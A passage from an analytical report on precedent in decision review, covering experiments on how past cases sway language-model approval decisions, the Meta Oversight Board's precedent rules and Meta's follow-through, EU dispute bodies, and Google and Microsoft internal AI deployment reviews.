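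This is some evidence that a file helps more when its cases are binding, which counts against treating decision summaries only as background reading. But the groups were small, and Chen and Zhang compared each version with the rules without directly testing the binding answers against the free ones.

They also measured accuracy, which is related to consistency but not the same. Suppose two reviewers make yes-or-no decisions, each matches the community's answer with probability *a*, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

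probability of agreement = *a*² + (1 − *a*)²

If two reviewers' accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, their agreement rises from 52% to 68%. Their agreement could rise further if both read the same misleading precedent and made the same mistake.

Deciding whether to remove a comment is also much simpler than reviewing a product. Participants did not have to explain why a precedent applied, and the community's past decisions served as the correct answers. A company panel often has no correct answers to check against, and its discussion is partly meant to determine whether the old decision was right.

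### Language models that judge with past cases in view

Reviewers who can't read hundreds of old files may use a language model to read them. Seah and his co-authors have proposed such a model for ethics committees. Among other things, it would prompt a board to justify a decision that departs from its precedents. The tool is useful only if the model treats past cases sensibly.

The same method raised language models' accuracy by 20.8 to 32.9 points in four of the five groups in Chen and Zhang's experiment. *Judge AI* (2026) also reported encouraging results from repeating earlier experiments on human judges, this time using a popular language model. The model applied precedent correctly and followed the law more accurately than the judges had. Its decisions closely resembled those of students who had taken part in the earlier work. It is debatable whether this makes the model a better judge,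 since experienced judges may have had reasons for departing from the law that the students missed. The result also suggests that a company shouldn't assume its most senior reviewers will follow a precedent merely because they have been shown it.

A newer experiment found that models can give past cases the wrong kind of weight. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on refund, warranty and similar requests under paraphrases of nine public policies. They chose 65 close calls, meaning requests that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sometimes approved and sometimes denied. They presented each request with three near-copies that differed in a few facts, and varied the decisions recorded for those copies.

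In one request, a guest wanted a refund because the hot water in a rented flat ran out after ten minutes. With no past cases to consult, DeepSeek approved it in three of six attempts. Yao and colleagues then added a record of three weaker claims, including one from guests who had left the hot tap running for an hour. DeepSeek never approved the new request when all three claims were recorded as having failed, and always approved it when they were recorded as having succeeded.

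The table shows DeepSeek's average approval rate across all the requests. Claims are "weaker" if the policy counted against them and "stronger" if it supported them.

| Past cases shown | Recorded decision | New request approved |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 51.5% |
| Weaker claims | Denied | 32.1% |
| Weaker claims | Approved | 76.7% |
| Weaker claims | Not shown | 58.5% |
| Stronger claims | Approved | 40.0% |
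| Stronger claims | Denied | 6.4% |
| Stronger claims | Not shown | 34.6% |

The model was spreading errors, because the past approvals were mistakes and it had instructions to apply the written criteria. Some of these shifts would have been right if it had been meant to follow precedent. If guests who caused their own problem got a refund, a guest with a better claim has a strong argument for one.

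The correctly decided cases are more troubling for anyone who wants a model to apply precedent. Neither a denial of a weaker claim nor an approval of a stronger one settles the new request, because a panel can distinguish either. Yet both made DeepSeek less likely to approve. The approvals may have had this effect because the new request looked weak in comparison. For example, ten minutes of hot water may have seemed a minor inconvenience when a past guest had no running water at all.

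Telling DeepSeek not to rely on recorded decisions reduced their effect but did not remove it. Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna also tended to follow recorded decisions. The largest models tested, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, showed no such tendency overall. Past claims still affected all six Claude and GPT models, including these two. When no decision was recorded, approval was 13 to 41 points lower with stronger past claims than with weaker ones.

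Past cases could make even a strong model worse at judging requests. Three people who had not helped write the material judged a sample of the requests using only the policy. GPT-6.1 Sol matched their answers 94.9% of the time when it saw no past cases. When a keyword search supplied similar past cases with correct decisions, its agreement fell by about 15 percentage points, and Claude Opus 5.5's fell by about 20.

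The conditions were deliberately hard. The requests were close calls for DeepSeek, the past cases were nearly identical to them, and each model decided from a short fact sheet. When Yao and colleagues instead showed DeepSeek near-copies of a different request under the same policy, the effect of the recorded decisions fell from about 40 points to 6, too small to distinguish from chance. A company's past cases will seldom match a new request as closely as the near-identical ones did, though a firm that reviews thousands of similar products may have many that do.

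The records also left out the reasons for each decision. A note such as "denied because the guests left the tap running" might have helped keep the model from applying that denial to a guest who had done nothing wrong. Yao and colleagues did not test this, but a company could do so by showing a model the same past cases with and without their reasons, swapping the recorded decisions, and repeating the test whenever it changed the model.

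## What a formal precedent rule has done in content moderation appeals

A company can keep excellent records of past decisions that nobody follows. The Oversight Board is a useful test of whether a formal precedent rule helps, because its charter specifies how much weight members should give to past rulings and it publishes its reasons. Its rulings concern posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, not AI deployments, and Meta reviews the risks of its new products separately.

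### How a case reaches the Board

People can appeal to the Board only after they have exhausted Meta's own appeals, either to have a post of theirs restored or to have a post they reported removed. Meta can also refer cases. The Board picks the few it will hear. Under Facebook's *Oversight Board Charter* (2019), written before the company renamed itself Meta, it should look for cases with "the greatest potential to guide future decisions and policies". A panel of five members decides each case, according to an Oversight Board glossary.

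The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* describes three types of decision, all binding on Meta. In a standard decision, the Board examines in depth whether Meta was right to remove or allow a post, and adds recommendations. The Board issues a summary decision when Meta changes its mind after learning that the Board has selected the case. Expedited decisions are for emergencies and take no more than 30 days from the Board's acceptance of the case, according to *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Board's report on its first five years. In 2023 the Board issued an expedited decision overturning Meta's removal of a video of a kidnapping during the Hamas attack on Israel.

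Summary decisions set no precedent for later panels, as the Board notes when it publishes them. This seems sensible because Meta has already conceded and nobody has argued the other side.

### The charter clause

Under Facebook's charter, the Board's earlier rulings have "precedential value", and panels should treat them as "highly persuasive" if the new case is substantially similar in its facts, applicable policies or other respects. This is weaker than binding precedent in a court, but a ruling still carries some weight with a panel that would have decided the earlier case differently.

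The charter has no rule about who may overrule a past decision or what a panel must write when it departs from one. The nearest substitute is that each panel circulates its draft decision to every Board member before publication, and a majority of the whole Board can send the case to a new panel. This gives a member who remembers a conflicting ruling a chance to object. An AI company could copy this with little effort by sending draft decisions on sensitive cases to all its reviewers.

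### One cartoon, two routes

A ruling can affect other posts if later panels find it persuasive, or through Meta's commitment to treat identical posts the same way. The Oversight Board's 2022 ruling on a Colombian cartoon shows the extent of each effect.

The cartoon showed police officers beating a man with batons. Meta keeps banks of images that its reviewers have judged to break the rules, and its systems automatically remove every new copy. Someone had wrongly added the cartoon to a bank. Of the people who lost their posts as a result, 215 appealed to Meta, and 98% of them won. But Meta left the image in the bank until the Board took up the case. This ad hoc approach was wasteful, because about 211 successful appeals did nothing for the next person who posted the cartoon.

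The Board overturned the removal. Suppose a later panel receives a different cartoon, of prison guards kicking a detainee. Under the charter clause, the Colombian ruling should be highly persuasive if the facts and the policy are close enough, which the panel can judge by reading the Board's reasons. This first route passes on the Board's reasoning, but only to cases the Board chooses to hear.

The second route covers what the charter calls "identical content with parallel context". In the 2019 text, Facebook promised only to analyse whether applying a ruling to such posts was technically and operationally feasible. In *Oversight Board cases*, Meta makes a firmer commitment to apply the ruling to them whenever possible. The cartoon was an easy case because the software that wrongly removed the copies could also recognise them. But a copy with a caption urging the police to hit harder would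 not have a parallel context, and a redrawn version would not be identical. Meta itself decides whether content is identical and whether its context is parallel. Some scholars have proposed involving users in deciding whether a Board precedent applies to a current dispute.

The successful appeals show that the mistake affected at least 211 posts, and many other people presumably never appealed. The Board's five-year report contains no count of the copies Meta restored after the ruling, and no total for identical posts across all rulings. Without those figures, outsiders can't judge how much the second route achieves.

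The ruling's largest effect may have come from the Board's accompanying recommendation that Meta reassess banked images when many users win their appeals. Meta introduced a system to detect spikes in successful appeals, which could help people whose posts have nothing to do with Colombia or the police.

Another Oversight Board case concerned a slogan from the 2022 protests in Iran. "Marg bar Khamenei" literally wishes death on the country's supreme leader at the time, but the Board argued that protesters were using it to mean "down with Khamenei". Meta agreed to allow the slogan during the protests. The Board reports that Instagram posts containing it then rose by 29% across the same set of pages, groups and accounts. The Board describes no comparison group, so some of that increase may have come from events in Iran.

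### How far the Board follows its own rulings

Tiedeke and Fertmann (2024), in *A Love Triangle*, examined how the Board used human rights law in the 53 case decisions it had published by November 2023. They found that the Board began regularly citing its own decisions as precedent in June 2022, almost a year and a half after its first rulings. They did not attempt a full count of these citations.

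A review body can cite its past decisions without being constrained by them. Meta's Oversight Board assesses each decision it reviews with a test from international human rights law, which asks whether a restriction on speech is clear, has a legitimate aim, and is necessary and proportionate. The Board often justified using this test by saying that it had done so in every earlier decision. Douek (2024), in *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, called this a "ritual incantation". Douek objected that the test was designed for governments, which can imprison people, and that the Board had never properly explained how it should apply to a company.

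Such citations make the Board's method consistent, but not necessarily its answers. Two panels could apply the proportionality test to the same post, cite the same earlier cases and reach different decisions. A ruling constrains the outcome of later cases only if it shows which considerations outweighed which, as in Horty's model.

The Oversight Board's September 2026 ruling *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* concerned a realistic fake video in which a Scottish councillor appeared to welcome refugees even if they committed rape. Meta left it up, arguing that it accused only some refugees. A majority of the Board ordered its removal because they thought it accused refugees as a group of serious crimes. A minority thought the video was aimed at the politician's supposed views, and that political speech deserved more protection.

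A later panel could distinguish that ruling if a fake video accused three named men at one hostel, because the majority had relied on the fact that the earlier video accused an entire group. If a video again accused all refugees, a panel that wanted to leave it up would need more than the argument about political speech, which the majority had already rejected.

Nobody seems to have tested whether the Board follows rulings that its current members dislike. The research described here does not compare the Board's decisions on closely similar posts, and it includes no example of the Board announcing that it was departing from an earlier ruling. Members may simply find the old rulings convincing. The Board may also have had fewer rulings to overrule, since Douek found that it often declined to give a clear answer in the hardest cases.

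Chala, in *Platform Oversight in Practice*, coded 147 of the Board's decisions from 2020 to 2025 and found that language affected the procedure but not the outcome. This offers some indirect evidence of consistency across languages, but the posts were all different, so it is much weaker than evidence from sending the same case to two panels.

### What Meta carried out

The Board says Meta has kept its promise to honour rulings on individual posts. Recommendations about policies and systems do not bind the company, but it has promised to answer each one publicly within 60 days, according to Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations*. Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) says the company had responded to 326 of them by the end of 2025.

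Some of the Oversight Board's recommendations have had large effects. Meta told the Board that the Arabic word "shaheed", loosely translated as "martyr", had led to more removals than any other word. Meta's rules treated the word as praise whenever it appeared near the name of someone on the company's list of dangerous people. After Meta adopted most of the Board's advice on the word, the Board measured a 19.5% rise in daily posts that contained it and had more than 50,000 views.

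The share of recommendations that Meta has carried out is less certain. The Oversight Board's five-year report put it at 75% of more than 300. A few months earlier, the Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* put it at 74% of 317, including recommendations still in progress and those that Meta described as work it already did. The later figure probably includes them too, in which case Meta has finished fewer than three-quarters.

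The Board and Meta also disagree about when a recommendation is complete. According to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025), the Board requires proof from Meta and often attaches a test to a recommendation. For example, it asked Meta to give researchers who had used CrowdTangle, an older tool for tracking posts, access to its replacement within three weeks of applying. The Board would consider this complete once Meta supplied a list of those researchers and showed that at least 75% had got access in time. Meta declined to share the list, citing privacy. It pointed to a new application portal and marked the recommendation complete.

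That was one of 89 recommendations in Meta's update for the second half of 2025. Meta classed 21 as complete, 49 as in progress and 17 as long-term work, and said it would give no further updates on the other two. A duty to respond evidently doesn't guarantee action, but it leaves a written record that outsiders can use to compare what the Board asked for with what Meta did.

### When Meta rewrote the policies

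On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would stop using outside fact-checkers in the United States and rely instead on Community Notes, which let users add context to posts. It also loosened its hate speech policy and renamed it Hateful Conduct.

Under the charter clause, a past ruling's weight depends partly on how similar the applicable policies are. When Meta changes a policy, earlier rulings that depended on the old wording become less persuasive without being overruled. Rulings that rest on human rights principles, or on a part of the policy that Meta left unchanged, should keep their weight.

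No study described here has traced what happened to each earlier ruling, but a few examples suggest mixed results. In 2021 a majority of the Board protected a satirical meme about Turkey's denial of the Armenian genocide, because Meta's rules made an exception for posts that condemn hatred or raise awareness of it. The Board also recommended that users be able to say in an appeal that an exception applied to them. *Adding context to user appeals*, an account of the feature that Meta then built, treats the exception as part of the renamed policy, so the ruling seems to have remained in effect after the name changed.

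Meta responded less fully to a recommendation on health misinformation. In 2023 the Board asked Meta to publish research on whether its penalties deterred accounts that repeatedly spread false claims. In late 2025 Meta noted that its approach to misinformation had changed several times since then, referred to other information it had shared, and closed the recommendation as complete.

The Board also responded to the new policies in a case about posts that supported riots in the UK. It asked Meta to keep comparing Community Notes with fact-checking on speed, accuracy and volume, and to report every six months. At the end of 2025, Meta was still assessing whether this was feasible. By then, Meta had asked the Board for advice on extending Community Notes beyond the United States.

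Meta can undo the Oversight Board's precedents by changing its own rules. Legislatures can also undo precedents by changing the law, but they are not usually a party to the case, whereas Meta is the company whose decisions the Board reviews. An AI company's executives would be in the same position as Meta if they rewrote the company's principles after an unwelcome refusal. One safeguard would be to require whoever changes a policy to list the past decisions that the change affects and say which still stand.

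### Europe's out-of-court bodies

The European Union has tried a system that produces far more decisions. Under Article 21 of its Digital Services Act, users can take a dispute with a platform to a certified independent body free of charge or, in Hungary, for a small fee. The platform must engage in good faith but need not follow the decision. Eder, Russo and colleagues, in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, counted nine such bodies in eight countries. Some of these authors work for one of the bodies, User Rights in Berlin.

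Appeals Centre Europe began with a grant from the trust that funds the Oversight Board, according to Tech Policy Press' *What We Can Learn From the First Digital Services Act Out-of-Court Dispute*. The centre made about 1,500 decisions in the period to August 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in more than three-quarters of them, according to its *Transparency Report* (2025). Its *Transparency Report* (2026) shows that in the year to March 2026 it received more than 24,000 disputes, found about 12,400 eligible and made 10,285 decisions.

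In 7,378 of those decisions (72%), the centre found for the user by default because the platform had not supplied the disputed content. Users won 88% of all the decisions if these defaults count as wins. In the 2,907 cases where staff saw the content, they overturned the platform 59% of the time, though the rate varied by type of dispute.

| Dispute | Decisions after seeing the content | Platform overturned |
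|---|---|---|
| Platform left up content that a user had reported | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| Platform removed the user's content | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Platform suspended the user's account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

A default decision is useless as precedent, because nobody has looked at the facts or given a reason that applies to another post. Platforms do not accept all the blame for default decisions. Black Belt News Network reported that YouTube said in 2025 that the centre lacked the privacy safeguards YouTube needed to share users' data.

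User Rights also mostly ruled against platforms, finding their original decisions unjustified in 84.4% of concluded cases. Eder and colleagues report that TikTok's final handling of the content matched the outcome at User Rights in nearly 90% of cases, while Meta's matched in only about 13%. Meta has followed the Oversight Board's rulings far more consistently, which suggests its promise to treat them as binding made a difference. The comparison is rough, though, because the Board decides a small number of prominent cases, while many of User Rights' decisions were defaults, which a platform may feel freer to ignore.

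Eder and colleagues describe no rule requiring these bodies to follow their own or one another's past decisions. They suggest that platforms look for trends across many decisions instead. For example, Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with 70% of platforms' decisions to leave up content reported as hate speech. That is good evidence that enforcement is too lax, and no single ruling could provide it. But a moderator judging one doubtful post would learn more from a reasoned decision on a similar post than from that percentage.

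### A few cases and millions of decisions

Many critics doubt that so few rulings can guide a company the size of Meta. The Oversight Board received more than 2.5 million appeals between October 2020 and March 2023, and had published 53 decisions by November 2023. Even if all 53 came from those appeals, the Board decided fewer than one in 47,000 of them. In February 2024 alone, Meta received more than 7 million appeals from people whose posts it had removed under its hate speech rules.

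The Board responds that it chooses cases that expose a wider fault. One ruling about a breast cancer post, for instance, led Meta to improve the software that recognises health content. Over 28 days in 2023, the change sent 1,000 more posts to human reviewers instead of straight to removal. The Colombian cartoon case also exposed a fault in how Meta managed its image banks.

This answers part of the objection, but it also shows that the rulings work mostly by changing rules and software. They can't help when nobody looks at a post. Two people reported the fake video of the Scottish councillor and appealed when Meta left it up, but no human at Meta reviewed it until the Board intervened. The Board ruled about ten months after the video appeared.

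The selection of cases also raises Schauer's worry that unusual disputes lead to bad rules. Chala found that the Board's cases were concentrated in a few countries, so moderators elsewhere have fewer local examples to work from.

Scale should be less of a problem for AI companies. A firm with 450 sensitive cases a year could have people read the relevant precedents before each decision, which Meta could never do for every post. The firm could also write up all the difficult cases, rather than hope that a few chosen ones were representative.

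### What made the rulings usable, and what limited them

The Board's decisions all set out the facts, the arguments, the applicable rules, the analysis and the conclusion in a fixed layout. Anyone can read them in a public database, and Douek notes that lawyers can also find them in Westlaw and Lexis+, the most widely used legal databases. Later panels have a stated reason to follow these decisions, and Meta has to answer the recommendations that come with them. The charter also gives members some protection if a ruling displeases the company, since it bars trustees from removing anyone over a decision about content. An AI company could adopt the layout, the rule that past decisions carry weight and the deadline for answering recommendations without publishing anything, but it would have to protect its reviewers from removal separately.

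The limits come mostly from what Meta controls. It decides which posts are identical, when a recommendation is complete and what its policies will be next year. It has also shaped which questions the Board can build precedent on. Users who wanted their accounts back brought 44% of the eligible disputes at Appeals Centre Europe. But the Board agreed to its first general review of how Meta disables accounts only in the second half of 2025, so people who had lost an account had few rulings to cite during the Board's first five years. By June 2026 the Board had "due process concerns" about the bans, according to *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* (Bell, 2026).

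## What AI companies disclose about their review records

AI companies keep most of their deployment reviews private, unlike the Oversight Board, whose rulings anyone can read. Google and Microsoft have described their reviews in enough detail to compare them with the five requirements for a usable precedent: recorded facts, recorded reasons, a way to find the case, some weight in later cases, and a rule for departing from it. This evidence comes directly from AI companies, unlike the findings on ethics committees and content appeals, but it is mostly the companies' own account, and they chose which cases to describe.

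### Google's comparison with case law

By late 2018, six months after publishing its AI principles, Google had carried out more than 100 reviews. Most projects fitted the principles, but Google modified some, including research on software that recognises speech from video of a speaker, and held back a small number. By 2022 the central review team was handling hundreds of reviews a year, according to Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022).

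Google's most direct statement about precedent is in *The AI Principles Review Process*, its outline of these reviews. Google writes that reviewers "apply precedents" in a way "similar to a case law process", and that a decision "can become a new precedent". It also notes that "each review is unique".

Both statements can be true, since courts follow precedent even though every lawsuit is unique too. The outline does not specify what reviewers must do when a precedent points to an answer they dislike. Google's *Putting our AI Principles into practice* (2020), a set of slides for a Japanese ministry, adds only that reviewers "look for precedents to apply". In Schauer's terms, a reviewer who looks only for helpful cases is reasoning by analogy, not following precedent.

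The slides also give three results from reviews of text-to-speech, the technology behind a cloned voice. One piece of work was "publishable with cautionary language", and one use was acceptable, "but only with user consent". The third result was a warning that releasing a model openly "can risk malicious use".

These outcomes were probably consistent, though a simple count would suggest otherwise, because a research paper, a finished product and a model that anyone can download give a fraudster very different amounts of help. But the slides leave out the facts of each case, which a later panel would need. If the panel reviewing the bank's voice clone had only the line about user consent, it couldn't tell whether the "user" was the person whose voice the system copied or the person who would hear it. That distinction would matter because the bank has the actor's consent but has never asked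 its callers for theirs.

### The hold on facial recognition

Google names one precedent in its outline, its approach to facial recognition. In 2018 the cloud business's product reviewers proposed not to offer a general-purpose facial recognition API, which customers could have built into their own software. The Advanced Technology Review Council, the group of senior executives that handles Google's most complex and "precedent-setting" cases, agreed. Google would hold off until it had worked through "important technology and policy questions", according to its *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021). The council advised the team to focus on narrower products.

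The team worked for several years, with advice from outside the company, on a tool that recognises celebrities. It asked the council to approve the tool before releasing it. Google describes the tool as "highly constrained" and says the team drew on the 2018 decision.

This comes close to distinguishing a precedent in the full sense. A general tool could help a customer identify a protester or a stranger on a train, whereas a celebrity tool presumably recognises only the people on its list, so it lacked the feature that counted against the first product. Because the council's membership rotates, the first decision may also have guided executives who had no part in making it, which habit alone could not have done.

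Google's published accounts do not list the technology and policy questions the company wanted to settle before lifting the hold. If a sales team proposed a general tool today and argued that those questions had been answered, a reviewer would need the internal file to check. Outsiders can see that Google kept to its decision for several years, but not what would have changed it.

### From refused loans to a policy

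Google's cloud business turned down a loan-scoring system in autumn 2020, and that decision seems to have been part of a longer series. Google had regarded unfairness in credit algorithms as a concern since 2017. In 2019 the cloud product committee considered possible credit products and concluded that, with the technology and data of the time, they could disadvantage people by race or gender. The committee reviewed the question again in mid-2020 and reached the same conclusion.

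In 2020 a second committee, of four senior executives who must all agree, considered several customer requests for custom systems to assess creditworthiness and decided not to pursue "many of these". That year Google's cloud business also paused all such custom work until it could adequately reduce the risks. The pause was still in force when the company described it in 2021.

After the pause, a policy would have covered a lender's request, and nobody would have needed to look up the earlier refusals. Before the pause, the second committee judged each request on its "particular use case" and refused "many", so it may have approved some. Those requests may have differed from the refused ones in a way that mattered, such as helping a bank explain a decision instead of making it, or the committee may have decided similar requests differently. Google's summary is too short to tell.

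Still, the credit decisions are good evidence that an AI company can build on its own cases. Google's reviewers returned to an old decision, reaffirmed it, met the same problem in customers' requests and then wrote a general policy. The Confidentiality Advisory Group in England and Wales wrote its categories in much the same way. Google said its policy would end when the risks were low enough, but did not explain who would decide this or on what evidence.

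### A library of real and invented cases

By 2022, Google's reviewers had a "growing library of cases" and a set of case studies that they used as references when making decisions. Teams requested reviews through an internal website that also held case studies, so a product team could read about an earlier project before submitting its own. It is unclear whether reviewers could search the collection by issue.

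Employees on a six-month fellowship supplement the real case studies with fictional scenarios about future problems, such as deepfakes and misinformation. Invented cases might ease Schauer's worry that real disputes are unrepresentative, because the writers can choose a typical situation instead of waiting for one. But a reviewer who wants to resist a determined sales team would do better with a real refusal, because no one has ever lost a sale over an invented case.

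Google's staff have also compiled a list of the harms that AI systems can cause, based on published research and on hundreds of analyses from the company's past reviews and consultations. Such a list helps reviewers file similar cases under the same terms.

Google also used the library to write guidance. At the time, the company promised not to build technology for surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms", a phrase that two panels could easily read differently. Staff studied trends in past cases, consulted outside human rights specialists and drafted a three-step test. Reviewers first consider how a customer will use a system, then who the customer is, and finally which safeguards would reduce the harm. They applied the draft to Dynamic World, which maps land use from satellite images, and concluded that its social benefit outweighed the risk.

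### Whether Google's decisions held when they became costly

A precedent is harder to follow when it means giving up sales. The hold on facial recognition and the refusals on credit both did, but Google says both lasted until at least 2021.

Google relaxed a restriction on image generators sooner. Reviewers saw that Parti and Imagen, which generate pictures from text, could produce deepfakes and violent or pornographic images of people, so Google blocked all pictures of people, even in internal testing. This disappointed the testers, especially because other companies' models allowed pictures of people. Researchers then generated 20,000 synthetic faces and found that existing software could reliably pick out the photorealistic ones. Google began to allow people in the pictures as long as no face looked like a photograph.

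Complaints and competition helped prompt this change, but the new evidence bore directly on one of the original reasons, the danger of deepfakes. Google also acknowledged that the filter did nothing about stereotyping, which was part of the reason it kept Imagen from the public in 2022. Google admitted the change and explained it, which is roughly what the Supreme Court asked of government agencies in *FCC v. Fox*.

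The council set a procedure for large language models instead of a limit. In 2021 it decided that research could continue cautiously but that no such model should launch without a full review under the AI principles. Reviewers appear to have taken this seriously, since LaMDA, a model built for conversation, had gone through eleven reviews by the end of 2022. But a company can keep requiring reviews while making them easier to pass. After Google chose to "recalibrate" its appetite for risk, the council's decision could remain in place and still stop fewer launches.

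Precedents also don't affect projects that never reach a panel. Dragonfly, a censored search engine that Google was developing for China, bypassed the review process.

Google's leaders made the largest change in February 2025, when they removed the company's pledges not to build weapons or surveillance technology that violates accepted norms. The three-step test for surveillance was an interpretation of one of those pledges. Reviewers could still cite the cases behind the test, but a sales team could now reply that those cases applied a promise the company no longer made. Google's leaders could therefore weaken the cases without overruling any of them, just as Meta could rewrite its hate speech policy without overruling the Oversight Board.

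Google's record therefore partly supports both sides of the argument about internal review. Its panels seem to have kept to several expensive decisions, which is more than a complete sceptic would predict. But sceptics are right that the panels' decisions depended on principles that others in the company could withdraw.

### How Microsoft's reviewers use earlier cases

Microsoft sends its riskiest projects to its Sensitive Uses programme. Staff must report any project that meets the programme's criteria, such as a serious effect on someone's rights or life opportunities. Specialists in the Office of Responsible AI then read the project team's assessment of the system's likely effects and work through the problems with them. The specialists refer especially novel or high-impact projects to a panel of experts from across the company. According to Microsoft's *Governing AI*, the review ends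 with requirements written for that project, on top of the company's general standard, or sometimes with a refusal.

The Aether Committee, which advises Microsoft on AI, originally ran these reviews. Eric Horvitz, a senior Microsoft scientist, co-founded the committee. *Aether Committee*, on his website, describes a review as including "consideration of precedent" from discussions and decisions on earlier cases. Reviewers write guidance for the company as well as for the team whose case they are reviewing.

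In the programme's early years, reviewers took difficult cases to the full Aether Committee. When a case raised a wider question, the committee gave senior executives summaries of several options and their trade-offs. These summaries seem close to what Seykora and colleagues wanted from ethics committees, because they were written while the arguments were still fresh. The Office of Responsible AI took over the programme in 2019, and it is unclear whether its staff still write them.

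A duty to consider precedent is weaker than a duty to follow it or explain why not. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes the cases as "fact-intensive" and in need of "bespoke" guidance, which resembles Google's remark that each review is unique. Reviewers who think this way will probably read old cases for ideas, but it is less clear whether they would impose a condition they thought unnecessary just because an earlier panel had imposed it.

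### A refused police contract and its three reasons

In its best-known refusal, Microsoft turned down a California police force that wanted to put facial recognition in officers' cars and body cameras and scan everyone they pulled over. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in April 2019 that officers would hold innocent women and minorities for questioning more often than other people. Claims Journal reported that this was because the system had learned mostly from pictures of white people and men.

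Microsoft later gave other reasons. Microsoft (2021) called the use premature and said it had concluded from the review that society needed both a debate about facial recognition and laws to govern it. In *Governing AI*, Microsoft also mentioned the difficulty of recognising faces in an uncontrolled environment.

These reasons support the same refusal but would lead to different decisions later. If the deciding reason was bias in the system, it would not justify refusing a system that recognises everyone equally well. If it was the lack of a law, even a perfect system could not be approved until legislation passed. If it was the use of the system on the street, the same software might be acceptable indoors.

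Microsoft did sell facial recognition to an American prison, which Weiss (2019) described as a more self-contained setting. That difference reconciles the sale with the refusal if Microsoft refused mainly because of the setting. It explains much less if the main objection was bias, because a system that confuses one Black man with another will also do so in a prison. Microsoft's reviewers may have recorded which reason mattered most, but the public accounts don't include that information.

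In 2021 Microsoft described the police refusal as a "redline" for that use and as an example of how reviews can produce new limits. The limit had already widened in June 2020, when Smith said that Microsoft would not sell facial recognition to any police department in the United States until there was a national law "grounded in human rights", according to *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police* (Vanian, 2020).

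IBM and Amazon announced limits in the same week, so outside pressure probably influenced the timing more than any company's past cases did. The three companies set different conditions for ending their limits. Amazon barred police from using its facial recognition technology for a year. IBM said it would stop selling facial recognition for the foreseeable future, which leaves a later reviewer with no test for when to resume. Microsoft tied its ban to the passage of a law, which anyone can check, although people could still argue about whether a particular law was good enough. Microsoft's condition is the closest of the three to a rule for departing from a precedent.

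### How cases become written guidance at Microsoft

Microsoft's reviewers look for patterns across cases and write "early steer" guidance that engineers can use before a formal policy exists. In 2024 they drafted guidance on audio systems, image editing and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence). Some of this guidance later informs company policy.

The reviews had earlier produced the Limited Access policy, which covers services such as facial recognition and Custom Neural Voice. Customers must apply, disclose the intended use and show that it matches one on a list of acceptable uses. Under such a policy, the bank that wanted an actor's voice would check the list, and nobody would have to read earlier banks' cases.

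A list is quick and predictable to use, but it carries less information than the cases behind it. Suppose the list includes "telephone customer service" because the reviewers were thinking of people who call their bank. An insurer could claim that this covers its calls about late premiums. A reviewer with only the list would have to argue about the wording, but the original file would show that nobody had considered pressure to pay.

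Two of Microsoft's voice products show how hard it is for outsiders to judge whether reviews are consistent. Custom Neural Voice is designed to copy a particular person's voice, and its reviews led to safeguards that included the speaker's consent. In 2024 reviewers considered Copilot Voice, which lets people talk to Microsoft's chatbot. One risk was again that the system might mimic a real person, and this time the product team added a check that blocks any speech too different from the voices on offer.

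The two answers look compatible, since copying someone's voice is the purpose of the first product and a malfunction in the second. Asking for consent would make no sense for a voice the system was never supposed to produce. But an outsider can't tell whether the second group of reviewers drew this distinction after reading the first decision or never looked at it.

The longer case studies that Microsoft now publishes leave the same doubt. Its account of the 2026 review of Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and manage a user's calendar, covers the main risks, how the team tested for them and the safeguards it added. Cowork must ask before it sends or changes anything, unless the user already gave permission in the original instructions. Microsoft didn't explain why it accepted that exception. A reviewer who later has to consider an agent that makes payments would want to know,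 because if the reason was that a mistaken email does limited damage, the exception shouldn't extend to money.

The account does not mention an earlier decision, and neither does the published case study on Copilot Health, which answers medical questions. Both products reached the public, as did Copilot Voice. Companies prefer to publicise reviews that ended well, but later reviewers would learn very little from a file of such cases about when to refuse a deployment.

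### Large counts and missing outcomes

Microsoft has published more figures than Google. It handled just over 600 Sensitive Uses cases from July 2019 to May 2023, or about 13 a month. By June 2026 the total had passed 1,900, and the rate over the previous 12 months was about 38 a month. Reviews of generative AI, which follow a separate route, nearly doubled over the same 12 months from about 1,300 in 2024.

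This growth is another reason to keep a good index. A few people could remember the most important of 13 cases a month, but probably not of 38, particularly if some of those people have since left. The growth also makes the file more useful than its age suggests, because most of its cases date from when generative AI was already in wide use.

The figures do not show whether companies' reviews are consistent. Microsoft breaks down its latest 450 cases by technology and type of customer, but not by result. Nearly 30% were custom systems for particular customers, and about a tenth of those were in financial services. Google said in 2022 that its reviewers approved most projects on condition that teams followed their suggestions, but gave no percentage. Even a full table of approvals and refusals would show only how strict a company was.

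After a prominent researcher left the company, Google changed how it reviews research papers in 2021 "to increase consistency and transparency". This suggests that reviews had treated authors unevenly, or at least that authors thought so. It would be useful to know whether the change worked.

Hadley and colleagues found in their interviews that some review boards can only advise. If such a board recommends against a project and managers go ahead anyway, its minutes will read like a refusal even though the organisation approved the project. Later reviewers would therefore need a file of past cases that records both the board's advice and what management decided.

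### What outside auditors might see

Outsiders may soon see more of some companies' procedures. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The White House has considered giving the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. For now, it reflects the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, an approach the vice president praised on the day of the signing (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

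The six companies in the accord are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Microsoft is not one of them, so the accord does not cover its 1,900 Sensitive Uses cases.

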